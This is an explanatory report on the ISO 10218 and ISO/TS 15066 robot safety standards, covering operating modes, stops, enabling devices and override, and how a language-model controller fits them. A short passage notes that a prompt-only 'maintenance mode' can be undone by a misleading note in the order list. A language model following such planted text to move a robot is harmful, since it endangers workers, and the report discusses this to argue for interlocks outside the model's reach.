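# Operating modes and human override in the industrial robot safety standards (ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066), and whether AI agents can meet them

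## What are ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, and what do they cover?

ISO 10218 is the principal international safety standard for industrial robots, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the machine or production cell built around it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, supplements ISO 10218 for workplaces where people share space with a moving robot. Among other things, these documents cover operating modes, which are selectable states of the control system that determine who may command motion and under which limits. They also require means by which a person can stop the robot, prevent it from moving or take control of it. In this report, "human override" refers to these means collectively, though the standards do not define the term.

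An industrial robot normally repeats a program that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand. Developers now also connect robots to language models, which choose the next task, write the program or generate the movement while the robot is working. Whether a robot controlled this way can meet ISO 10218 depends first on what counts as part of the robot, who is responsible for each part, and where the scope of the standard ends.

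### A loading arm and three ways to control it

As an example, a six-axis arm bolted to the floor of a machine shop picks metal blanks from a rack, loads them into a milling machine and removes the finished parts. A language model uses the order list and camera images to decide which blank to load next, when to wait and when to set a bad part aside. A worker refills the rack, clears jams and sometimes has to step inside the fence around the arm.

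The arm has a language-model controller, in which a language model or a model built on one chooses the robot's tasks, code or motions. There are three main kinds of language-model controller.

- **A model that picks from fixed skills.** Engineers program and test a list of skills such as "load blank" or "open gripper", and the model chooses which to run and in what order. Conventional code still produces every movement.
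- **A model that writes robot code.** Given an instruction, the model composes a new program from motion commands, loops and conditions, and the robot runs it. Engineers know the commands in advance but not the program.
- **A vision-language-action model (VLA).** This is a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. No readable program stands between the instruction and the movement for anyone to check.

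The loading arm uses the first kind unless stated otherwise.

### What counts as the robot

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is written mainly for robot manufacturers and treats the robot as partly completed machinery. An arm on a pallet has no gripper and no job, so nobody can yet say how it might hurt someone in use. In Part 2, ISO (2025) turns to the completed machine, from its design and commissioning through operation and maintenance to disposal. The definitions nest inside one another:

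| Term | What it comprises | In the machine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | Manipulator with its actuators, robot control, and the means to teach or program it, including any communications interface | The arm, its control cabinet, the hand-held teach pendant and the network connection |
| Robot system | The robot plus its end-effector (the tool on the end of the arm) and the sensors and equipment that support the tool | The above plus the gripper and its camera |
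| Robot application | The robot system plus workpieces, task program and supporting machinery | The above plus the blanks, the loading program and the milling machine |
| Robot cell | One or more applications plus the safeguarded spaces and safeguards | The above plus the fence, the gate and the floor inside |

ISO (2020), the draft of Part 1 circulated for comment, defined the task program as the instructions for motion and auxiliary functions that make up the robot's specific task, and noted that the integrator or the user generates it. The draft distinguished it from the control program, the built-in instructions that give a robot its capabilities and that users normally don't change. It listed algorithms working from sensor data as one way to produce a task program, so it allowed for software-generated programs before language models reached the factory. Still, the definition fits only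 loosely when a program changes with every order and neither the integrator nor the user reads it before it runs.

It is less clear which part covers the language model itself. The model could count as a means of programming the robot, which would put it under Part 1, or as a source of the task program, which would put it under Part 2. Part 2 fits the loading arm better, because someone adds the model after the arm has left the manufacturer's factory. The interface through which the model sends its commands is part of the robot in either case.

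### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer builds the robot and follows Part 1, while the integrator turns it into a working application and follows Part 2. In the 2020 draft, ISO made the integrator responsible for the safety strategy, including the protective measures and the connections between control systems. Under that draft, the integrator can be an engineering company, the manufacturer or the user.

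Here, "user" means the organisation that uses the robot and is responsible for the operators. In software, the word usually means the person at the keyboard. An operator is a person who runs, adjusts, cleans, maintains or repairs the machine. The draft also counts people who are likely to be near the machine but have no task there, such as a colleague who walks past the cell on the way to lunch.

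In the machine shop, a robot maker sells the arm, and an engineering firm, the integrator, builds the cell and connects the language model. The shop is the user, and the worker at the rack is an operator. If the shop itself later connects a language model, it becomes the integrator and takes on the integrator's work under Part 2. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that the integrator must give the user an instruction handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and its limits. For the loading arm, the handbook would have to state which tasks the model may choose.

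### The place of ISO 10218 among machine safety standards

Machine safety standards come in three types. ISO 12100, the type-A standard, gives general principles for designing any machine and assessing its risks. Type-B standards, such as ISO 13850 on emergency stops, each cover one aspect that many machines share. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine, and both parts of ISO 10218 are type-C standards. Where a type-C standard differs from the more general ones, it takes precedence for machines built to it.

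ISO 10218 still relies heavily on more general safety standards. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause and reports that the risk assessment chapter of Part 1 shrank from six paragraphs, with a list of points to consider, to a single requirement to assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100. Both parts cover hazards from intended use and from misuse that the manufacturer or integrator can reasonably foresee. An integrator therefore has to know in advance roughly what the robot will do, which is easy with a fixed program but takes more thought when a model chooses the tasks.

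### Safety functions, performance levels and robot classes

A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. Speed monitoring is one, because if it fails, the arm can exceed its speed limit undetected. So are the emergency stop, which a person triggers, and the protective stop, which a safeguard or safety function triggers, for instance when someone opens the gate in the fence. A worker who has to move the arm from close by may hold an enabling device, a three-position switch that permits motion only while it is held in the middle position.

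A performance level (PL) grades how reliably the control system carries out such a function, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The scale comes from ISO 13849-1, and each letter corresponds to a range of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 use a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). A performance level applies to a particular safety function and is little evidence of how reliable the rest of the software is. In the loading arm, speed monitoring needs a performance level, but the model's choice of blank doesn't, as long as a wrong choice can only spoil a part. Designers commonly separate safety functions from the rest of the software by running them on a safety controller, which has its own hardware and software, is built and validated to a performance level, and acts regardless of what the task controller does.

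How high the grade must be now depends partly on the robot. The 2011 edition of Part 1 had one general requirement, PL d or SIL 2. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, and Hartmann and colleagues give the limits for Class I:

- the manipulator has a mass of no more than 10 kg, counting all its moving parts;
- its maximum force is no more than 50 N, about the weight of five litres of water;
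- its speed is no more than 250 mm/s, or 0.9 km/h, well below walking pace.

A robot that exceeds these limits is in Class II, which keeps the PL d or SIL 2 requirement. Class I needs only PL b or SIL 1, on the reasoning that small, slow robots can do less harm. An arm that lifts steel blanks into a milling machine will almost certainly be in Class II. The limits don't depend on the type of controller, so replacing a fixed program with a language model doesn't change the robot's class.

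### From 2006 to the 2025 editions

ISO published the first edition of Part 1 in 2006, then revised it in 2011 and issued Part 2 for the first time. The usual way to protect people then was to keep them out of the robot's reach while it moved, but manufacturers were starting to sell lighter arms for work beside people. Part 1 of 2011 already contained the definition of "collaborative operation" that the 2016 technical specification uses, so Hartmann and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics. The edition did lack detail, which ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, supplied. It described four ways for robots and people to work together and gave limits for contact between them, with a warning that the field was young and the values for power and force limiting would probably change.

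The next revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Both parts came out in February 2025 and are far longer than the previous editions. Hartmann and colleagues count 81 defined terms in Part 1, up from 38 in 2011, and report that the chapter on design and risk reduction has roughly tripled in length. The standard also covers cybersecurity for the first time, which is relevant to any robot arm that takes commands over a network.

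Most of ISO/TS 15066 went into Part 2, and the term "collaborative robot" disappeared. ISO explains that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. Risk depends partly on the load, which ISO illustrates with a small but harmful one, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The same arm could carry either, so a label on the arm would not show whether its load is dangerous. A collaborative application is now one that contains at least one collaborative task, a portion of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and an operator are in the same safeguarded space. The rest of the sequence need not be collaborative, so the loading arm could work at full speed behind its fence for most of the shift and share space with the worker only while the rack is being refilled.

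ISO has not withdrawn ISO/TS 15066, however. It reviewed and confirmed *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) in 2022 and still lists it as current, with the status "to be revised". A narrower replacement is under way. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives 23 June 2025 as the starting date for ISO 15066-1, which covers biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact, and lists the 2016 specification as its previous edition. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the Irish standards body, includes the project in its work programme for 2026 onwards. Anyone designing a new cell should start from Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and treat the old specification as background.

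### Where the scope ends

ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, which ISO describes as workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults. These include laboratories, pharmaceutical plants and warehouses as well as factories. The standard does not cover service robots that the public can approach, household robots, medical robots, military and police robots, or machines that lift people. A robot that tidies a kitchen is therefore outside the standard whatever controls it, and its success there is little evidence that it would comply in a factory.

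An arm on a mobile platform counts as an industrial robot under the 2025 definition, but neither part of ISO 10218 covers the hazards of the platform driving around. This exclusion doesn't affect the loading arm, which is bolted down. For a humanoid in a warehouse, ISO 10218 could cover what the arms do but not the risk of the whole machine falling on someone. ISO is preparing separate documents for hazards from mobility. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* is a working draft for machines that travel on the ground, and ISO/CD 25785-1, a draft for robots that must actively keep their balance, has gone to committee consultation.

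The current edition of Part 1 does not apply to robots built before it was published, so a shop that connects a language model to an arm built in 2019 is using a robot designed under the 2011 edition.

### Voluntary, and for sale

An ISO standard has no legal force by itself, but gains it when a law refers to it or a contract requires it. In the European Union, following the standard can be "one voluntary means" of meeting the legal requirements for machinery, according to ISO's European edition. National and regional bodies reissue the text under their own numbers, such as R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada. Following a standard does not guarantee compliance with the law, and the British printing of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

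ISO also charges for the standards. The 223-page Part 2 of its *Robotics* (2025) costs 227 Swiss francs, and the 33-page ISO/TS 15066 costs 179. The free previews contain the table of contents, introduction, scope and first definitions, but not the clauses on modes and stopping. Public discussion of those clauses therefore relies on drafts and published comparisons, which sometimes contain errors. For example, Hartmann and colleagues describe the 2025 edition of Part 1 as free of mandatory regional endorsement, but the preview of the European edition shows that the European standards committee CEN approved it on 3 January 2025 and requires its members to withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

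## Which operating modes must a robot have, and how may it change between them?

Every industrial robot needs an automatic mode and a manual reduced-speed mode, and it may also have a manual high-speed mode. A person chooses the mode with a selector. Turning the selector must not start any motion, and the robot begins production only after someone deliberately starts it. In the machine shop, the language model can therefore choose the arm's next task in automatic mode, but a person must set the mode.

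ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment — Part 1* (2020 draft) defines manual mode as direct control of the robot by an operator, and automatic mode as the robot carrying out programmed tasks. Automatic mode alone is not enough because people sometimes have to work close to a powered arm. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, some setting work has to take place inside the safeguarded space. Manufacturers therefore build modes for setting and programming into every robot before an integrator adds anything to it.

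Clause 5.2.7 of Part 1 covers the robot's own modes, and clause 5.7 of Part 2 covers modes and other control functions for the finished cell. ISO lists "mode requirements" among the main changes in the 2025 edition of Part 1. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new clause strictly separates the three modes and defines more precisely how a person activates each one, which limits apply and which functions must be working. Many of the detailed rules go back to the 2011 edition.

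### The three modes

| | Automatic | Manual reduced speed | Manual high speed (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Production | Teaching positions, setting up, checking programs | Checking programs at working speed |
| What commands motion | The task program | The person with the teach pendant | The task program, for as long as a person holds the pendant controls |
| Who may be inside the safeguarded space | Nobody, except during a collaborative task | The person with the enabling device | The person with the enabling device, if the check is impossible from outside |
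| Speed | As programmed | At most 250 mm/s | Up to the programmed speed, starting at 250 mm/s or less |
| What must be working | Fence, gate switch and other safeguards; emergency stop | Enabling device, speed monitoring, emergency stop | Enabling device, hold-to-run control, emergency stop |

In automatic mode, the robot's control system "operates in accordance with the task programme". This definition comes from the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging data between machines and took it from ISO 10218. Nobody has to hold a switch while the arm moves, so only the fence and the other safeguards protect people, and the arm may run only while those safeguards are working. Switching out of automatic mode stops the arm.

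Manual reduced speed is the mode in which the worker is most likely to stand next to a moving arm. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at an automation company, also calls this mode "T1" and "teach". The 250 mm/s limit applies to the tool centre point, a reference point that the integrator usually sets at the working end of the tool. If the worker takes half a second to react, the tool travels about 12 cm at this limit, compared with a metre at 2 m/s.

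The Class I limit has the same value but applies in every mode. The loading arm can go faster, so its control system has to limit its speed while someone is teaching it. According to KEBA's specialists, who were describing the draft, the new edition makes clear that Class II robots need safe speed monitoring in this mode. A safety function has to check the actual speed and stop the arm if it goes over the limit, even if the program commands slow movement.

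If the worker teaches the arm by typing "up five centimetres" into a tablet connected to the language model, the tablet appears to be a teach pendant. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* defines a teach pendant as a hand-held control station with which someone can program, move or actuate the robot. The tablet would therefore need an enabling device and everything else the standard requires of pendants. A tablet that only shows which blank the model has chosen is not a pendant, because the definition excludes devices that only display information.

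### Manual high speed and program verification

Some faults appear only at working speed. A hose that clears the rack at 250 mm/s may swing into it at 2 m/s, or a workpiece may slip in the gripper. Manual high-speed mode lets someone watch for such faults from close by. It is for verifying programs, not for production runs, however short.

The 2011 edition required a person to select manual high-speed mode with one deliberate action and confirm it with a second. The arm had to start at no more than 250 mm/s, and the person could then raise the speed in steps from the pendant, which showed the current setting. The person had to keep hold of the enabling device and also keep pressing a hold-to-run control, and the arm stopped if they let go of either.

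ISO's 2020 draft defined program verification as running a task program to confirm the robot's path and the performance of the process. The check can cover the whole path of the tool centre point or one segment, and the robot can execute one instruction at a time or run continuously. Verification applies to new applications and to edits of existing ones. For example, if an engineer changes the "load blank" skill so that the gripper approaches from the left, someone has to run the new version and watch where the arm goes.

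With the gate closed, the shop can run a skill at full speed in automatic mode and watch from outside, so nobody has to stand inside the fence. This is one reason many cells don't need manual high speed. The engineers can verify every skill on the loading arm's list this way, but it is less clear whether that verifies the whole program when a model puts the skills in a new order each day.

### Choosing a mode

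The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a switch whose key can be removed in every position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. Another selection method, such as access codes, may replace the selector if it restricts the use of certain functions.

This wording is from the 2011 edition, although the article presents it as the 2025 text. The article's list of excluded robots is also out of date, since it includes micro-robots that move less than 1 mm, which the 2025 scope doesn't mention. The rule still holds, because ISO 12100 and IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, both contain it in nearly the same words, and the 2025 edition makes both standards part of its own requirements. ISO also matches clause 5.2.7 to the section on mode selection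 in the Machinery Directive, the European Union's law on machine safety. That section requires either a lockable selector with one mode per position or another method that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator. It also requires the selected mode to override all other modes, but never the emergency stop.

ANSI confusingly gives two different lists of the three modes. The first is teach, play and remote, which are labels from some manufacturers' pendants, and the second, a few lines later, is the standard's own. Teach corresponds to manual mode and play to automatic mode, while remote describes where commands come from.

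Mode selectors vary between robots. Universal Robots' *PolyScope 5*, the software manual for a widely used make of arm, explains how to move mode selection from the teach pendant to a separate device, which can be a key switch with redundant wiring or a dedicated safety PLC (a programmable controller built to run safety functions). Once the integrator has done this, nobody can switch between automatic and manual from the pendant. ABB's *IRB 14000* (2018), a manual for a two-armed robot, lists a mode selector in the pendant's software as a deviation from the 2011 edition. Evidently, an on-screen menu is not equivalent to a lockable switch by default, and it must keep unauthorised people out as a lock does.

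The language model must also be unable to change the mode. Access codes limit functions to certain operators, who are people, so it makes no sense to give the model one. If a safety PLC supplies the mode signal, the integrator must ensure that no model output can reach the PLC input that sets the mode.

The selected mode must also be visible. Hartmann and colleagues note that the annex of symbols in Part 1 has grown from two symbols, both for operating modes, to seven, including symbols for power off, emergency stop and external control. The external control symbol would suit a cell where software outside the robot supplies its tasks, but it would be of little use if workers couldn't see it from the gate.

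### From manual mode back to production

Suppose the worker has been inside the fence, teaching the arm a new position at the rack. Getting back to production takes four steps.

1. The worker leaves the safeguarded space, closes the gate and restores any safeguard that the manual work required them to suspend.
2. The worker turns the selector to automatic. The arm stays still.
3. The worker checks that nobody is inside and presses the reset button, which is outside the fence with a clear view of the whole space.
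4. The worker presses start, and the arm begins to run.

The second and fourth steps are separate because IEC 60204-1 says that selecting a mode must not by itself start the machine, and that starting it requires a separate action. Without that rule, someone who turned the key just to check whether the pendant had locked up could set the arm moving while a colleague was still at the rack.

The third step releases the start/restart interlock, which holds the arm still until a person clears it. IEC 61496-1, the standard for light curtains and similar sensors, requires a restart interlock to act after a person has triggered the sensor during a dangerous part of the cycle, after a change of operating mode, and after a change in the means of starting the machine. Hartmann and colleagues count the interlock and its reset (clause 5.5.2) among the safety functions that are new to Part 1 in 2025.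 Annex I, which is informative, illustrates how to implement them. Part 2 has a matching clause, 5.5.7, and its own Annex P, because in a finished cell the gate and light curtains are usually part of the integrator's equipment, not the robot.

Under ISO 13849-1, a manual reset must be a deliberate act, can succeed only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working, and must not cause any motion. It only allows the control system to accept a start command. The reset button's position also matters, because if a worker inside the fence could reach through and press it, a reset would not show that the worker had left.

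Clause 5.2.9 of Part 1 covers how automatic operation is started. The 2011 edition did not allow anyone to start it from the pendant alone and required a separate confirmation from outside the safeguarded space. The pendant is the one control that workers carry into the cell, so a start button on it could let them begin full-speed production while still inside. The 2020 draft still covered this subject in the clause on controlling the robot, next to the teach pendant, but the final text gives it a separate clause.

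### Protection from unexpected start-up

Both parts of ISO 10218 also require protection from unexpected start-up and refer to ISO 14118 for it. That standard covers unintended starts caused by a control system fault, outside interference, someone accidentally pressing a start button, or power returning after a cut. An arm that was running when the power failed must not restart by itself when the power returns.

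ISO 14118 treats movement within an automatic cycle differently. The movement is intended, but the operator may still not expect it, so the standard relies on safeguards to prevent accidents. This matters more when a language model controls the tasks than when a fixed program does. A fixed program pauses for the same few seconds in each cycle, and people working beside the machine get used to its rhythm. With a language model, the loading arm may stand still for four minutes and look switched off while the model waits for a delivery to appear in the camera image, and then reach for the rack.

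The standard doesn't require anyone to press the start button before each of these movements. The Machinery Directive allows a machine in automatic mode to start, or restart after a stoppage, without anyone intervening, so long as this doesn't create a hazardous situation. The model can therefore keep requesting tasks all shift after a single start, but only because the fence keeps people away from the arm. A status light that distinguishes "waiting" from "off" would help the worker, but it doesn't replace the gate switch. Both parts of the standard have clauses on status indication.

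### The loading arm as a table of states

These rules can be written as a table. The machine shop has left out the manual high-speed mode, so the selector has two positions and the arm has five states. "Locked" means the start/restart interlock is holding the arm still, and "ready" means someone has reset the interlock.

| Current state | Event | Next state | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
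| Manual, still | Worker holds the enabling device in its middle position and presses a motion key | Manual, moving (at most 250 mm/s) | Emergency stop still pressed in; fault in a safety function |
| Manual, moving | Worker lets go of the key or the enabling device, or squeezes the device fully | Manual, still | Nothing |
| Manual, moving | Someone presses the emergency stop, or speed monitoring detects more than 250 mm/s | Manual, still | Nothing |
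| Manual, still or moving | Worker turns the selector to automatic | Automatic, locked | Nothing |
| Automatic, locked | Worker presses reset outside the fence | Automatic, ready | Gate open; emergency stop still pressed in; fault in a safety function |
| Automatic, ready | Worker presses start | Automatic, running | Milling machine not ready |
| Automatic, running | Model requests a skill | Automatic, running | Skill not on the list; another skill still running; a condition for the skill not met, such as an open door on the milling machine |
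| Automatic, running | Worker presses the normal stop button | Automatic, ready | Nothing |
| Automatic, ready or running | Gate opens, someone presses the emergency stop, or another safety function trips | Automatic, locked | Nothing |
| Any automatic state | Worker turns the selector to manual | Manual, still | Nothing |
| Any state | Power fails and returns | Manual, still, or automatic, locked, depending on the selector | Nothing |

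Any combination that isn't in the table has no effect. For example, if the worker presses start while the arm is locked, the arm stays locked. If the model requests a skill while the worker is teaching, nothing happens.

The last column shows a deliberate pattern in which several things can block a change that leads towards motion, but nothing can block one that leads to standstill. An arm designed to finish placing its blank before responding to the gate switch would break that pattern, even if the skill's programmer thought there was a good reason for the delay.

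The model appears in only one row. It can't turn the selector, reset the interlock or press start, and the control system should discard any request the model sends in another state. If the system stored the request, the arm might act on it after the restart, even though the model made the decision before the worker went in.

A similar problem arises when the gate interrupts a task halfway. In the 2020 draft, a protective stop keeps the program logic to make restarting easier. That works well for a fixed program, which can resume at the next instruction. But the worker may have moved the blank that the model was about to pick, so it is safer for the model to take a new camera image after the restart and choose again.

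If the shop later wanted manual high speed, it would need a third position on the selector, two more states (still and moving), and rows for the confirming action and the hold-to-run control. The handbook would also change, because ISO's contents list for Part 2 includes a separate clause on describing the operating modes to the user.

### What "predictable" means here

Stated as a formula, the table is a function:

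next state = f(current state, event, blocking conditions)

The table fixes exactly one permitted result for each set of inputs, which makes the result predictable. The same event can have different results in different states. For example, opening the gate stops a running arm in automatic mode but changes nothing in manual mode, where the worker needs the gate open to get in.

A language model isn't predictable in this sense. Given the same order list and almost the same camera image, it might choose a steel blank on Monday and an aluminium one on Tuesday. The table still works when the model is inconsistent, because any request either runs a skill from the list or leaves the arm doing nothing. The uncertainty about what the model will choose is confined to a single state.

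This also keeps testing manageable. Five states and about ten kinds of event make roughly 50 combinations, not counting the blocking conditions, and an integrator can try each one before the cell goes into production. If the model could reset the interlock, testing each combination would no longer be enough. Whether the arm left the locked state would depend on the model's recent inputs, so a successful test would be weak evidence of how the cell would behave the next day.

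The table controls when the arm may move, but not where it goes. With fixed skills this hardly matters, because the engineers have already watched each movement. If the model wrote its own robot code, or a VLA generated the motions directly, the table could stay almost the same, but the row for the model's requests would cover movements that nobody had seen. The safety of the running state would then depend entirely on the fence and on limits to the arm's speed and reach.

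### What doesn't count as an operating mode

The word "mode" turns up in other places around a robot, and three of them are easy to confuse with the operating modes.

Collaborative methods protect a person who shares the space with the arm. In speed and separation monitoring, for example, the arm slows down or stops as someone approaches. Hartmann and colleagues describe these methods as safety functions built into the robot. When the arm slows down because the worker has stepped up to the rack, it is still in automatic mode and following its task program. It hasn't switched to manual reduced speed, and the worker hasn't gained direct control of it.

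Local and remote control differ in where someone operates the machine from. In the 2020 draft, ISO defined local control as a state in which only the machine's own panel or pendant affects its operation. Part 2 covers both in clause 5.7.6, and ISO matches one part of that clause to the same section of the Machinery Directive as mode selection. The choice between local and remote therefore deserves as much care as the choice of mode. If the loading arm's model runs on a server elsewhere in the building, switching to local control has to cut off the model's requests.

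The third is a "mode" that exists only in a language model's instructions. A developer can tell the model in its prompt that the system is now in maintenance mode and that it must keep the arm still. The model will usually comply, and a worker who sees "maintenance mode" on a screen may well believe that the arm can't move. But a prompt can't be locked in position like a key-operated selector, and the model still has every command it had before. A misleading note in the order list, or a later instruction from someone else, could lead it to request a skill anyway.

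The control system can safely report the selector's position to the model, so that the model stops requesting skills while the worker is teaching and doesn't treat the refusals as a fault. If that message is lost, the model makes a few requests that the control system refuses, and the arm stays where it is.

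## How must a person be able to stop the robot or take control of it?

ISO 10218 divides human override among several functions. A person can press an emergency stop or a normal stop, prevent movement by letting go of an enabling device, or take sole control of the arm with a teach pendant. Safeguards such as the gate switch also stop the arm without anyone pressing a button. Each function acts at a different point between the language model's command and the arm's motors, and none depends on the model's output.

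Clause 5.4 of ISO 10218 Part 1 covers the emergency, protective and normal stops, and clause 5.5 covers single point of control and the enabling function. ISO matches each of the three stops to a different requirement of the Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, reports that the European Union listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A robot that follows these clauses is therefore now presumed to conform to the matching requirements.

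### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power supply of the motors. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them in a line each. In a six-axis arm, the sequences typically look like this:

| Category | Sequence | Motor power afterwards | Which stops may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety circuit cuts the power at once. The brakes, which need current to stay open, clamp the joints. | Off | Emergency, protective, normal |
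| 1 | The motors keep their power and slow the joints under control. The safety circuit then cuts the power, and the brakes close. | Off | Emergency, protective, normal |
| 2 | The motors slow the joints under control, then hold the arm in place while a safety function checks that it stays there. | On | Protective |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but the arm can leave its programmed path as it stops. A category 1 stop normally keeps it on the path. Production can resume fastest after a category 2 stop, but the motors stay powered, so a fault could still move the arm. The 2011 edition therefore required at least one protective stop of category 0 or 1, and allowed a category 2 stop only in addition to it, with monitoring that cuts the power if the arm moves. The 2025 edition gives this monitored standstill its own clause, 5.5.5.

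### The emergency stop

JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, from a motor manufacturer's manual, restates the IEC 60204-1 rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and must override all other functions in all modes. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, adds that the stop must be available at all times and stay in force until someone resets it where it was triggered. The device can be a mushroom-shaped button, a rope, a bar or, in some cases, a pedal. ISO 10218 now refers to the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, which keeps these rules.

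IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of Part 2 requires an emergency stop to end all hazardous machine functions, while a protective stop only has to end those that the protective device is meant to control. In the machine shop, the emergency stop beside the gate should therefore stop the milling spindle too. It may also affect the gripper. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the emergency stop removes power from the tool's connections, but the protective stop does not. A gripper that needs that power to stay closed would drop its steel blank when someone pressed the emergency stop.

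ISO 12100 classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure, which means that it supplements guards and other safeguards and can't replace them. Universal Robots gives the reason in its table: the stop works only if a person acts. The distance the arm travels before it stands still is roughly

distance = speed × (human reaction time + system response time) + ½ × speed × braking time

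Suppose the arm is moving at 2 m/s, someone takes one second to notice the danger and hit a nearby button, the control system responds in 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.4 seconds. The arm travels 2.2 m before it begins to slow and another 0.4 m while braking. The total of 2.6 m is farther than many six-axis arms can reach. If a gate switch triggers the stop, the one-second human reaction time is eliminated and the distance falls to 0.6 m.

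A person in danger may not be able to reach a stop button. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, describes a worker who entered a robot's space during automatic operation and was pinned between the back of the arm and a post. It lists, among the possible causes, perimeter guarding that let someone in without triggering a protective stop. IBF Solutions also lists a stricter default reliability grade for the protective stop (PL d) than for the emergency stop (PL c).

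Stopping also isn't enough if the arm has already trapped someone, because the brakes then hold the arm in place. Part 1 has a separate clause (5.8) on moving the arm without drive power, and the handbook must explain how. On many arms, a person releases the brakes one joint at a time and pushes the arm. ISO 13850 therefore forbids an emergency stop from disabling anything meant to free trapped people.

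### The protective stop

A protective stop is the main protection in a fenced cell. The OPC Foundation cites the 2011 rule that every robot must have at least one protective stop function that an integrator can connect to external protective devices. In the machine shop, two separate circuits connect the gate switch to the safety controller, and the arm stops if either circuit opens.

The arm must stop before anyone can reach it. In the example above, response and braking take half a second, during which a person walking briskly at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. The gate must therefore be at least that far from the nearest point the arm can reach, and in practice farther, since a person can stretch out a hand.

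Stopping distance depends on speed, load and how far the arm is extended. Hartmann and colleagues describe two new safety functions, stopping time limiting and stopping distance limiting. In Universal Robots' version, the arm slows down whenever it would otherwise take longer than the set limit to stop. For robots without these functions, the manufacturer has to measure stopping performance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension. The model in the machine shop selects whether the arm picks up a light aluminium blank or a heavy steel one, so the integrator has to position the fence based on the stopping distance with the heaviest blank on the list, at the fastest speed and the longest reach.

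Protective stops can happen many times a shift. According to Universal Robots, the robot may then resume automatically or wait for a manual reset, depending on how the integrator sets it up. Automatic resumption is dangerous if the sensor can't tell whether someone is still inside. In another of OSHA's cases, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the arm struck the worker.

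### The normal stop

The normal stop is for routine use, such as the end of a shift. It should bring the machine to rest without dropping its load. IBF Solutions explains that the committee added it partly because the Machinery Directive requires one and partly to discourage misuse of the emergency stop. Workers will use the emergency stop for everyday breaks if they have no other convenient way to stop the arm.

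Under the directive, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, which suggests category 0 or 1. Category 1 fits the loading arm better because it is less likely to jolt the blank out of the gripper. If a stop leaves the power on, the directive treats it as an "operational stop", which the control system must monitor. ISO matches this requirement to the clause on protective stops.

### Why the enabling device has three positions

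An enabling device, usually a grip switch on the pendant, protects someone teaching the arm from inside the fence. The arm stops if they release the switch or squeeze it hard. They can't rely on the gate switch, because the gate is already open.

An ordinary two-position switch would stop the arm only if the person let go. Tests have shown that people in an emergency may either let go of an object or hold it tighter, according to a note from the American robot standard reproduced in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, from the switch manufacturer IDEC, describes both reactions as reflexes that the three-position switch uses to stop the machine, so the person doesn't have to find a button or even decide to stop.

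As the hand relaxes after a panic grip, the switch passes back through the middle position, and a simple design would permit motion again there. The contacts of Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device* stay open on the way back, so the person has to let go completely and start over. IEC 60947-5-8 is the product standard for these switches, and Part 1 now includes it in its own requirements.

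Moving an enabling device out of its middle position triggers a protective stop, for which IBF Solutions gives a default performance level of PL d. If two people are inside the fence, each needs their own device. On Universal Robots' arms, the enabling function switches off as soon as any connected device leaves its middle position, so either person can stop the arm, and both must hold their devices in the middle position for it to move.

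The enabling device has no effect in automatic mode. Universal Robots warns that if the integrator hasn't connected a separate mode switch, the setting on the screen determines whether the enabling function is active. If someone takes the pendant through the gate with the screen still set to "automatic", the enabling device won't work.

### Whose command the arm follows

Single point of control means that only one source at a time can command motion. Under the 2011 edition, no other source may start a movement or take over control while the robot is under pendant control. In manual mode, the pendant therefore takes precedence over the language model, the milling machine and any office computer. The 2025 edition lists single point of control first among its "other safety functions", so its failure itself counts as a danger.

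The Machinery Directive requires that using one control position prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. While a technician is holding the pendant, a colleague outside the fence can't drive the arm but can still stop it.

In automatic mode, the main distinction is usually between local control, at the cell, and remote control. Hartmann and colleagues report that clause 5.7.6.3 of Part 2 sets conditions for activating remote control and gives priority to local control. A person at the cell can see who is near the arm, but someone in an office or a model processing a camera image may not be able to.

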